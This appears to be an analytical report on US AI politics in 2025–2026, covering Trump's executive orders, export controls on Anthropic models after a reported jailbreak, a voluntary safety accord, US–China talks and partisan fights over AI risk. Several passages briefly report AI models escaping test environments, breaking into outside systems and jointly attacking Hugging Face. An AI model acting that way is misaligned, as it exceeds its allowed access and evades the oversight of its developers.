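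Developers can decline all of this. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Biden's reporting rules were mandatory, but they required only information, not the access to models that Trump's order requests. Trump's order also directs the Justice Department to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

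Ropes & Gray (2026) call the order the administration's "first direct engagement" with evaluating frontier models before their release. The Action Plan had recommended testing models for the same dangers a year earlier, and in June 2026 the administration set up an official process for doing so and brought in the NSA. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) therefore seems to overstate the break with earlier policy.

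### When the government stepped in

Less than two weeks later, the administration acted much more forcefully when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even within the United States. Saunders describes in *AIPolitics 21* how the controls barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic temporarily withdrew both models because it could hardly check every user's citizenship.

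The stated reason was a safety problem. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way to get around the model's restrictions. The company replied that the flaw was narrow and that models already on the market carried the same risks.

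Some critics suspected that the administration wanted to hurt Anthropic. The Pentagon had earlier imposed sanctions on the company, which a court blocked with a preliminary injunction. The digital rights group EFF calls the sanctions retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* quotes Adam Thierer, who had welcomed the end of Biden's order, as saying that the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic".

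Both explanations could be true. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic, so Jassy had little reason to invent a danger, and a flaw in a powerful hacking model could be a real emergency. But officials who already disliked the company may have been quicker to act against it. Either way, Trump's government used export law to force a commercial model off the market, a step for which Biden's order had provided no procedure.

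Trump also suggested that the government own part of the largest AI companies, according to Saunders. The idea did not become policy, but it was far from the tech right's hope that government would stay out of the industry.

### A "morally binding" accord

On September 29, 2026, two weeks after calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax, Trump signed a safety accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure the models don't hack other systems. An internal team should check that those controls work, an outside evaluator should check them again, and independent board members should oversee the whole arrangement.

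Those commitments respond directly to AI risk. Several of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems or escaped test environments. But the accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. According to the text, Congress or regulators might eventually turn the measures into law. Sacks said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Amodei called the pact only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

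The accord is weaker because no one outside the companies can enforce it. A company that skipped its outside audit would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but not a fine. Supporters can reply that the companies agreed to more than Biden's reporting rules required, and did so without waiting for Congress.

The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in official communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order binds government employees but does not change the technology. It will also cause confusion, because specialists use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people, the kind safety advocates fear most, while federal documents may now use the word for programs that do routine tasks such as sorting mail.

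### What Trump and Xi put in writing

China was the administration's main reason for moving quickly on AI, but Trump also began to discuss AI risk with Chinese President Xi Jinping. Both governments published statements after a summit in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel could help if, for example, an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network and Beijing mistook it for an attack.

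The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The US trade representative said there were "no specific new AI developments" (quoted in Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

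The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement on CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes. Later he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second promise is much narrower. A ship's defense system that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first but probably not the second.

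Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. It is therefore unclear which version the two leaders accepted. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was much narrower, but it was clear which decisions it covered.

Chip policy has been just as uneven. The Action Plan called for denying advanced computing power to America's adversaries, but Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than Biden's rules had permitted. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the action against Anthropic "baffling" because it came from officials willing to loosen chip export controls. Then, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including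 for Chinese companies that rent computing power in overseas data centers. Bessent said the H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a license.

### Did the accelerationists get a president who slowed AI down?

Some journalists think the tech right made a bad bargain. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* calls Trump a "decel", the accelerationists' insult for people who want to slow technology down. The summary in Techmeme's *In backing Trump, effective accelerationists like Musk and Andreessen got a "Decel-in-Chief"* bases this criticism on Trump driving talented researchers away and imposing tariffs that hurt technology companies.

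This test is fair because it judges the president by results rather than speeches. A laboratory that can't hire a Chinese or Indian researcher loses that person's work, and tariffs on steel and electrical equipment make data centers more expensive. But Trump exempted computers and many chips from his broadest tariffs in April 2025, and AI companies kept building data centers and releasing stronger models rapidly. The right comparison is with how fast AI would have developed under a different president, which nobody can observe. The evidence supports the narrower claim that parts of Trump's wider program worked against his AI policy.

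The 2025 article predates the action against Anthropic, a better example of Trump slowing an AI company down. Commentators disagreed about what the events of 2026 meant. In May, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described the accelerationists as losing influence. After the June order, Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of the think tank CSIS took the opposite view in the title of their commentary, *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*.

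The fate of the May draft supports Mehta and Williams. The accelerationists got the signing postponed, and the review period in the final order was two-thirds shorter. But they had no similar success with the export controls later that month. The tech right won a government that has few AI rules but still intervenes in AI companies' business. Without clear rules, a company can suddenly learn that it is no longer allowed to sell its best model to foreigners. For an investor, that may be worse than a reporting requirement with a published threshold.

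### What became binding

Each part of the package has fared differently.

| Part of the package | Binding policy | Speeches, requests and voluntary promises | Reversals and contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast development | Faster federal permits for data centers | Calls to win the race with China | Tariffs; export controls that took two models off the market |
| Little regulation | Repeal of Biden's reporting rules | Requests that Congress override state laws | Direct intervention against Anthropic |
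| Dismissal of AI risk | None | Vance's Paris speech | CAISI's tests, the NSA's role, the September accord |
| Trump's wider program | "Woke AI" terms in federal contracts | Appeals to free speech | Sales of advanced chips to China |

The repeal of Biden's order is the administration's clearest deregulatory success. Preempting state laws mattered more to the tech right, but Trump could not do it alone. His lawsuits and funding threats pressured states but did not cancel their laws.

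Of all the parts of the package, the dismissal of AI risk influenced policy least. Officials took "safety" out of an institute's name and mocked AI safety abroad, but they kept testing models for dangerous abilities and expanded that work after Mythos appeared. They wrote about hackers, weapons and national security rather than extinction. Some of those precautions would also help against a model that its makers couldn't control, but companies can still refuse the tests.

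## How was worry about AI risk recast as a partisan cause?

In the fall of 2025, while federal agencies were planning tests for dangerous AI models, President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, was telling Americans that rich donors had paid to frighten them about AI. In October he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning lobbying for rules that would favor the company. In November he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's distrust of AI. Both charges concerned the motives of people who warn about AI and did not address whether the warnings are right. By September 2026, Trump was making a much blunter version of the same argument.

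### Sacks against Anthropic

According to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*, the quarrel began with an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, objected to people playing down how disruptive AI could be. Sacks answered on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy".

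This charge repeated Andreessen's point about bootleggers, which a Democrat could also have made, but Sacks made it partisan. In a post that 404 Media quotes, he wrote that Anthropic had an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states". Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and supported California's SB 53, whose rules on publishing safety protocols have nothing to do with a model's politics.

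SB 53 is a poor example of regulatory capture. Its requirement to publish safety policies applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which includes Anthropic and leaves out nearly every startup. A company that wanted to crush small rivals would have asked for a rule that covered them. Anthropic could still gain something, since it had published safety policies for years and a competitor without any would have to write them. A reputation for caution probably also helps it sell to banks and hospitals. But those advantages look small compared with the damage from a fight with the federal government.

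The claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" seems even weaker. The company lobbied for some rules, but most states had passed AI laws of some kind by then, many of them on matters such as faked images.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that his company, the administration and leaders of both parties wanted the same thing. According to Fortune (2025), he quoted Vice President Vance to rebut Sacks. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" but acknowledged that his firm owned part of the company.

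### Who pays for the worry

For his second charge, Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict AI rules or a halt to advanced AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that she traces much of their funding to a few donors who support effective altruism. They include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud at his crypto exchange FTX. By her count, these donors have spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most.

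Some of the money behind work on AI risk went to Washington. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the think tank RAND $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, according to Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023). RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. The foundation had also set aside nearly $3 million for a fellowship program whose fellows went to work at the Pentagon, the State Department and congressional committees that deal with AI. Tallinn and Moskovitz were also early investors in Anthropic, and FTX put in about $500 million. Conservatives have good reason to ask questions when the same few people finance an AI company, research on the dangers of AI and some of the staff advising Congress.

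Sacks went further, claiming that "propaganda money" had bought a worldwide publicity campaign. But Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure includes money for studying AI risk, and Open Philanthropy funds technical research on alignment. Nobody has shown how much of the total went to persuading the public.

Sacks cited polling as evidence that the campaign had worked. In China, 83% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with only 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including press freedom. Stanford's AI Index reports the same two figures, along with 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands, so American opinion looks fairly ordinary for a rich Western country. The donors may also have influenced opinion abroad, but Sacks would need evidence that people had heard their message and changed their minds because of it.

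Open Philanthropy answered that it sees both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks in AI and supports nonpartisan work. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the movement was more fragmented and "less sinister" than Sacks believed. He also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which aren't what the billionaires talk about. If donors worried about AI doom had created the public's distrust, one would expect the public to talk more about doom.

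### What a motive can prove

Sacks argues that warnings about AI are the product of money from certain donors, who want people to fear AI and who support many of the people issuing the warnings. But a warning produced this way can still be correct. Companies that sell smoke alarms pay for advertisements about house fires, for example, and house fires are a real danger. Adelstein made the same point when he said that wealthy people taking a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it".

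Motives matter when a claim depends on someone's word. If a researcher says his former employer ignored its safety staff, outsiders mostly have to trust him, so they should ask who is paying him. His motives matter less if he says an AI model broke into another company's computers, because outsiders can ask that company. Funding can also affect which true things people hear about. A foundation that pays a hundred researchers to look for dangers, and none to look for reasons to relax, will probably get a lopsided literature even if every researcher is honest. That would be a good reason to check the research, though not to assume it is wrong.

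Sacks spent a lot of time on safety advocates, even though many of them like technology and the populists who want to protect jobs and children from AI are much more hostile to it. Anton Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, suggests that safety advocates were a politically safe target: "there are no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators." If Sacks had dismissed fears about jobs or children's mental health in the same way, powerful Republicans would have started to question why the tech right was so close to the president. Leicht thinks old Silicon Valley feuds and real mistakes by the safety movement also played a part.

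This explanation fits Sacks's choice of targets well. It is slightly overstated because, as Leicht himself mentions, Senator Hawley and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, had sponsored a bill with safety proposals. Leicht also explains only why attacking the advocates was convenient for Sacks, which does not show that the attacks were wrong.

### A contract dispute becomes a story about Biden

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic spying, and presented this as a limit on how its product could be used. Trump treated the refusal as an attack on the country. On February 27, 2026, he accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", as quoted by MRC Free Speech America. He said the company was risking American lives and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

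That post contains a serious argument, which is that voters choose a president to command the armed forces and nobody elected Anthropic. But a company that declines to sell something for a particular use is not overriding the Constitution, and the government can buy from a competitor. Anthropic's limits were not obviously left-wing either, since many MAGA populists also dislike government surveillance. Only the limit on autonomous weapons has much to do with AI risk.

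Two days later Sacks endorsed Andreessen's story about his meetings with Biden administration officials and added that the staff responsible had gone to work for Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over". His post got nearly 60 million views. Dan Schneider of the Media Research Center, a conservative advocacy group, then linked the disagreement about weapons and surveillance to the conservative case against online censorship. He pointed to Biden-era grants that he said had paid for algorithms to eliminate right-leaning media.

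Sacks named nobody, but he was right that people from Biden's AI team went to Anthropic. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, became the company's head of national security policy. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, took a job there, and Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House adviser on AI, has advised the company. RAND's Matheny, who had worked on technology at Biden's White House, is a weaker example. He joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors, but he did so in September 2023, while Biden was still president, and stepped down a few months later.

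The hires give Republicans some reason to expect Anthropic's policy staff to lean Democratic. But the hires don't show that any of these people said what Andreessen remembers hearing, or that Anthropic was rewarding them for past favors. Officials who know a lot about AI have few obvious employers when their party loses the White House, and AI companies are the most obvious ones.

### September 2026

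On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had done research there and at OpenAI for three years, and said the two companies cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that they were "gambling with our lives" and that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Tharp reports in *Washington wakes to the politics of doom* (2026) that the thread got more than 170 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%.

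*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. This time there was a recent example. OpenAI had disclosed that some of its experimental models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and AI models. The attack shows, without anyone having to trust Coxon, that models had got out of their makers' control, but it doesn't show that AI will kill everyone.

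Both liberals and conservatives were among the first to react, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher's Apocalyptic Warning That AI May 'Kill Us All' Sends Chills* (Gilmour, 2026). Politicians split within days. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, issued statements in the first 48 hours. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Barack Obama told donors at a private fundraiser that Democrats should make AI regulation a centerpiece of their agenda if they won the House. Speaker Mike Johnson said that action by Congress would hand the AI race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said, half joking, that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American.

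Democrats therefore helped make the warnings a partisan issue before Trump had posted about them. Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego did ask for a bipartisan committee, but a Republican who heard about Obama's remarks could reasonably conclude that Democrats intended to use the issue politically.

The hosts of *All-In*, a popular podcast run by four technology investors including Sacks, went further on September 11, spending much of an episode describing the alarm as an organized "doomer" campaign, according to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026). They suggested it was a "psyop" (psychological operation) connected to the coming election and to growing competition from open-source AI. The next day, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman and Musk also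 called for restraint.

### Was it a psyop?

On September 16, Sacks said that Coxon's resignation looked "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Conservative media had already taken up the idea. *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (Pinsker, 2026) put "AI doomerism" in the same story as the presidential ambitions of California's Democratic governor. A Daily Wire commentary (2026) asked how a "random guy" had appeared on nearly every television station in one night.

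The technology publication Pirate Wires soon reported, citing unnamed sources, that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent safety advocates as clients, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with any outside organization. One source said the firm had also arranged interviews in advance for Nate Soares, another well-known advocate, at the time Coxon went public. The report survives in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, a post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to a conservative forum. In *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, Smith (2026) took the report as proof that Coxon had misled people.

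If the sources are right, Coxon's denial was false and somebody planned at least part of the publicity. That would be a fair reason to trust him less about things only he saw. But a publicist can't arrange 170 million views, and the report doesn't say that anyone told Coxon what to believe or paid him to resign. Professional help with interviews is also normal, and companies that think AI is safe use it routinely.

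There is less evidence for the rest of the theory. Tharp looked at 26 candidates in 13 fairly close Senate races and found that only six listed AI as an issue on their websites. Hardly any of the candidates in battleground states had mentioned Coxon by September 14. If Democrats had planned the scare for the election, their candidates would probably have talked about it more. The argument about open-source AI makes more sense for the companies, which charge for their models and would benefit from rules against free ones. But Coxon attacked Anthropic and OpenAI by name, and the slowdown Amodei wanted would have applied to Anthropic too.

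### Trump's list of hoaxes

Trump entered the argument on September 14 with six posts. He called the fear of an AI takeover "even wilder than the RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX, or the Global Warming Scam", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He described opponents of AI and data centers as "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", and accused Amodei of pretending to be "a 'perfect little angel'". He also blamed Democrats for the panic and, according to Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026), compared the warnings to his two impeachments.

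The same day, Trump called Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speaker. Basu reports that Trump told thousands of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over", and that the crowd loved it. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if the AI industry slowed down, but Huang's doubts about catastrophe could still be right.

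Trump's version of the argument is far easier to follow than Sacks's, which requires knowing what effective altruism is, who Moskovitz is and what his foundation funds. Trump's supporters already had an opinion about the Russia investigation. Once he grouped AI risk with it, they could use that party cue to choose a side without learning anything about AI. Trump also made the issue personal. Sacks had accused donors and a company of misleading the public, while Trump treated the warnings as another attack on him. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

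The word "hoax" also implies that the warnings are false, which Sacks's argument doesn't require, since a warning can serve somebody's interests and still be true. Trump gave little evidence that this one was false beyond its resemblance to the other supposed hoaxes, which have little in common. Scientists have measured the warming of the climate for more than a century. The special counsel who investigated Russia found that it had interfered in the 2016 election but did not establish that Trump's campaign had conspired with it. The warning of an AI takeover is a prediction, and someone could be right about any one of these three subjects and wrong about the other two.

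Gordon K (2026), in *Climate Exchange*, argues that people predicting disaster from AI sound just like people predicting disaster from climate change. A conservative who believes that experts exaggerated the danger of climate change, and who notices that the proposed cure is more government both times, may want unusually good evidence before believing the warnings about AI. That is a reason for caution, but the people raising the alarm in September were mostly not the experts who had warned about climate change. They included the heads of the leading AI companies, among them Musk, who had spent heavily to get Trump elected.

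Trump and Sacks also disagree about what the companies want. Sacks said Anthropic was asking for rules because it would profit from them. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If Trump is right that regulation would ruin the companies, Sacks's theory of regulatory capture is hard to defend, and one obvious answer to Trump's question is that the companies are frightened.

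Trump also argued that slowing down would help China, a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. His posts are best read as rejecting new laws rather than all precautions. In the same series, according to ABC News, he boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and two weeks later he signed the safety accord with the companies. Vance and Johnson backed the posts, but some Republicans did not.

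White House spokesman Kush Desai told Basu that Trump listens to many kinds of experts, and that staying in touch with technology leaders had widened America's lead. Basu also reports that some people inside the AI companies feared that anyone who warned about a catastrophe would from then on sound like an opponent of Trump.

### The same argument from the other side

Critics of the tech right question motives in much the same way. Gizmodo points to the business interests of Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks co-founded. Sacks and the firm said they had sold much of their AI holdings. But in July 2025 Craft led a $22 million investment in Vultron, which makes AI tools for federal contractors, and Vultron's announcement mentioned that Craft's co-founder advised the White House on AI. It is fair to ask about the business interests of a public official who can influence what the government buys,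 but those interests have no bearing on whether Open Philanthropy funds what Sacks says it funds, or on whether AI is dangerous.

404 Media wrote that Amodei's reply to the administration was "clearly designed to calm investors". In September 2026 the comedian Hal Sparks told two hosts who have spent decades opposing the right that talk of extinction was a sales pitch for venture capitalists and regulators (Schecter, Shuster and Sparks, 2026, *Hal Sparks*). They argued about it for more than an hour, and neither host was fully persuaded. Sparks's charge closely resembles the one Sacks made against Anthropic, though their audiences had different politics.

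In *The AI safety vibe shift*, the columnist Casey Newton (2026) concedes that people can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and seeking regulatory capture when they warn about their own products, but he still takes the warnings seriously. He also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Readers who ignored every interested party would have to ignore Newton, Amodei, Hoffman, Huang and Sacks, and would struggle to find anyone else who knew the technology well.

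## Do Republican politicians and activists accept the package?

Before 2024, Republican officeholders worried about AI nearly as much as Democrats did and disagreed with them mainly about what government should do. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. They also traced how four AI laws passed state legislatures. Only 129 offices answered the survey, or about 2%, though they came from 44 states.

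### What officials thought before 2024

Of the legislators who answered, 65% thought it was better to start regulating AI right away than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. On other questions, the gap between the parties ranged from small to large.

| Legislators' view | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
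| Would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits when police use AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits for autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits when AI automates work | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits for self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

Only about 84 Republicans and 43 Democrats took part, so chance could produce a gap of up to roughly 18 points. The gaps on regulation, police and weapons are larger than that. But a real difference of ten points could easily go undetected in a survey this small, so similar answers on the other questions are only weak evidence that the parties agree. None of these questions is about AI escaping human control.

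Local officials gave similar answers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and about 500 more in 2023. Democrats and Republicans mostly expected the same effects from AI, but Democrats were readier to support policies to address them. In 2022, 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans said the government should regulate AI. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, the figures were 84% and 68%. Support had risen faster among Republicans, halving the gap from 32 points to 16. The investors who joined Trump in 2024 were therefore going against a recent trend among their new party's local officials.

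### Four ways an issue becomes partisan

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that could make an issue partisan: how lawmakers define the problem, which policy tools they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue ends up in.

In 2019 Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature voted on a bill about software that helps judges decide which defendants to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents denied that racial bias was a problem. The Republican sponsor dropped that requirement but kept a rule that the public could inspect how the software worked, and the bill passed unanimously. In Colorado, a 2021 bill about racial discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. After 2024 the national argument resembled Colorado's more than Idaho's, because Biden had included equity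 as a principle in his AI order and Trump targeted "woke AI" in his own, which tied AI to an existing partisan dispute.

In 2019, Illinois lawmakers of both parties agreed that employers should tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, a group of Republicans voted against making some employers report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. The new rule had no enforcement provisions, but the opponents still saw it as a burden on small businesses. Federal preemption is awkward for Republicans because it fits their preference for fewer rules on business but conflicts with their preference for letting states decide for themselves.

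It also mattered who testified. Six academics supported Colorado's 2022 restrictions on facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed them, one from a young company with little lobbying experience. Some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill a year earlier voted for the restrictions. In Idaho, the bail industry supported regulation because the software threatened its business. By 2026 the best-known voices on AI were billionaires, companies with huge lobbying budgets, and Anthropic, which had hired several of Biden's advisers. Republican legislators have more reason to be wary of them than of computer science professors.

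Jacobson and colleagues call the choice of policy area "subsystem shopping". Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which kept the debate from being only about crime. Republicans in Congress now frame AI in similar ways. Josh Hawley treats it as a matter of protecting children and workers, while Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, treats it as a matter of business and competition with China.

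The study covers only laws that passed, so it can't show how often these triggers defeat a bill. It still helps explain what followed, because after 2024 the same triggers divided Republicans from one another as well as from Democrats.

### The ban that 99 senators voted to remove

In May 2025, House Republicans put a clause in Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI. It exempted general laws that treat AI like anything else and laws that make AI easier to deploy. The House passed the bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a prominent Trump ally in the House, later said she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted against the bill if she had. She objected that the clause violated states' rights and that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

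Eight Republican state lawmakers attacked the plan at an event that Pluribus News covered. Utah state senator Heidi Balderree called federal interference with the states "a constitutional issue". Seventeen Republican governors also asked congressional leaders to drop the clause. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* suggests that the prospect of a decade without rules was itself making people on the right nervous about what could go wrong.

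In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, partly because Senate rules limit what a budget bill can contain. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee still objected because she wanted to keep her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses.

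The deal lasted about a day. To be exempt, a state law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics warned that companies would use that phrase to challenge the laws the exemption was supposed to protect. Steve Bannon, other populists and children's safety groups campaigned against the ban. Blackburn withdrew her support on June 30, saying that Congress should pass its own protections before it blocked the states'. She then sponsored an amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, to delete the ban, which the Senate passed 99–1 early the next morning.

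That margin greatly overstates Republican opposition to the ban. Republicans held 53 seats, so the 47 Democrats needed only four Republican votes to delete the clause. Once Blackburn joined Hawley and the other Republican opponents, the ban had probably lost, and its supporters had no reason to defend it on the record. Cruz himself voted to delete it. The result is compatible with anywhere from four to 52 Republican senators actually opposing the ban.

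The vote is also a poor measure of concern about AI risk. Some Republicans wanted to protect country singers, some children, and others had constitutional concerns. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator who voted to keep the ban, in September 2026 rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax.

### From the Senate vote to Trump's order

Supporters of preemption soon tried again. Common Dreams quotes a lawmaker who complained at a hearing on chatbot risks that colleagues were working on a moratorium "behind closed doors". Cruz and Representative Brett Guthrie wanted one in the annual defense bill, but their party left it out, according to Beecher Local's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium* (2025).

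Trump then signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025. Beecher Local's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails* (2025) found that none of the Republicans in Congress who had warned about AI had condemned the order by the following afternoon, though less than a day had passed and some may still have been reading it. Only Blackburn had commented, writing that Trump was "right" about the need for federal standards.

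Blackburn's support was less of a reversal than it seems, because in July she had objected to blocking state laws before federal protections existed, and Trump's order called for a federal law. Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reports that by March 2026 she was in touch with the White House about a much longer bill of her own, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming also accepted preemption. "I'm normally a states' rights girl," she says in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, but she considers AI interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. Florida congressman Byron Donalds, however, told NOTUS that he opposed a blanket moratorium because states were well placed to deal with privacy and safety.

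State Republicans resisted more openly. In March 2026, more than 50 Republican state lawmakers asked Trump to stop pressuring Utah and other states to abandon AI bills, according to QOSHE's *GOP state lawmakers urge White House to halt efforts* (2026), a copy of an article from The Hill. The lawmakers called state action "fully consistent with conservative principles". Utah's bill proposed that developers of the most advanced models publish public safety and child protection plans, so the dispute was about AI risk as well as federalism. By June, Republican and Democratic legislators were regulating AI despite Trump's warnings, according to Levy's *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (2026).

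State legislators had a stake in this fight because preemption would take away some of their power. Members of Congress would gain power from it, and they had more to fear from a president who intervenes in their primaries. Those incentives could explain much of the difference between the two groups, even if neither had thought harder about AI than the other.

### What the populists object to

The conflict between the tech right and MAGA populists began before any of these votes. Around the end of 2024, Bannon and Elon Musk fought publicly over visas for skilled foreign workers, whom technology companies want to hire. The Dispatch describes a split over AI among congressional Republicans, with one group that wants light regulation so that American companies can beat China and another that fears job losses and rapid social change.

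Vice President Vance tried to reconcile the two sides in March 2025 at a conference organized by Andreessen's firm. NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* reports his argument that cheap foreign labor had held back innovation and that technology makes workers more valuable in the long run. Whether AI does so depends on how it changes a job. A nurse who spends less time on paperwork can see more patients, which makes her work more valuable, but a trucking company no longer needs a driver for a truck that drives itself. Populists expect many more jobs to disappear this way.

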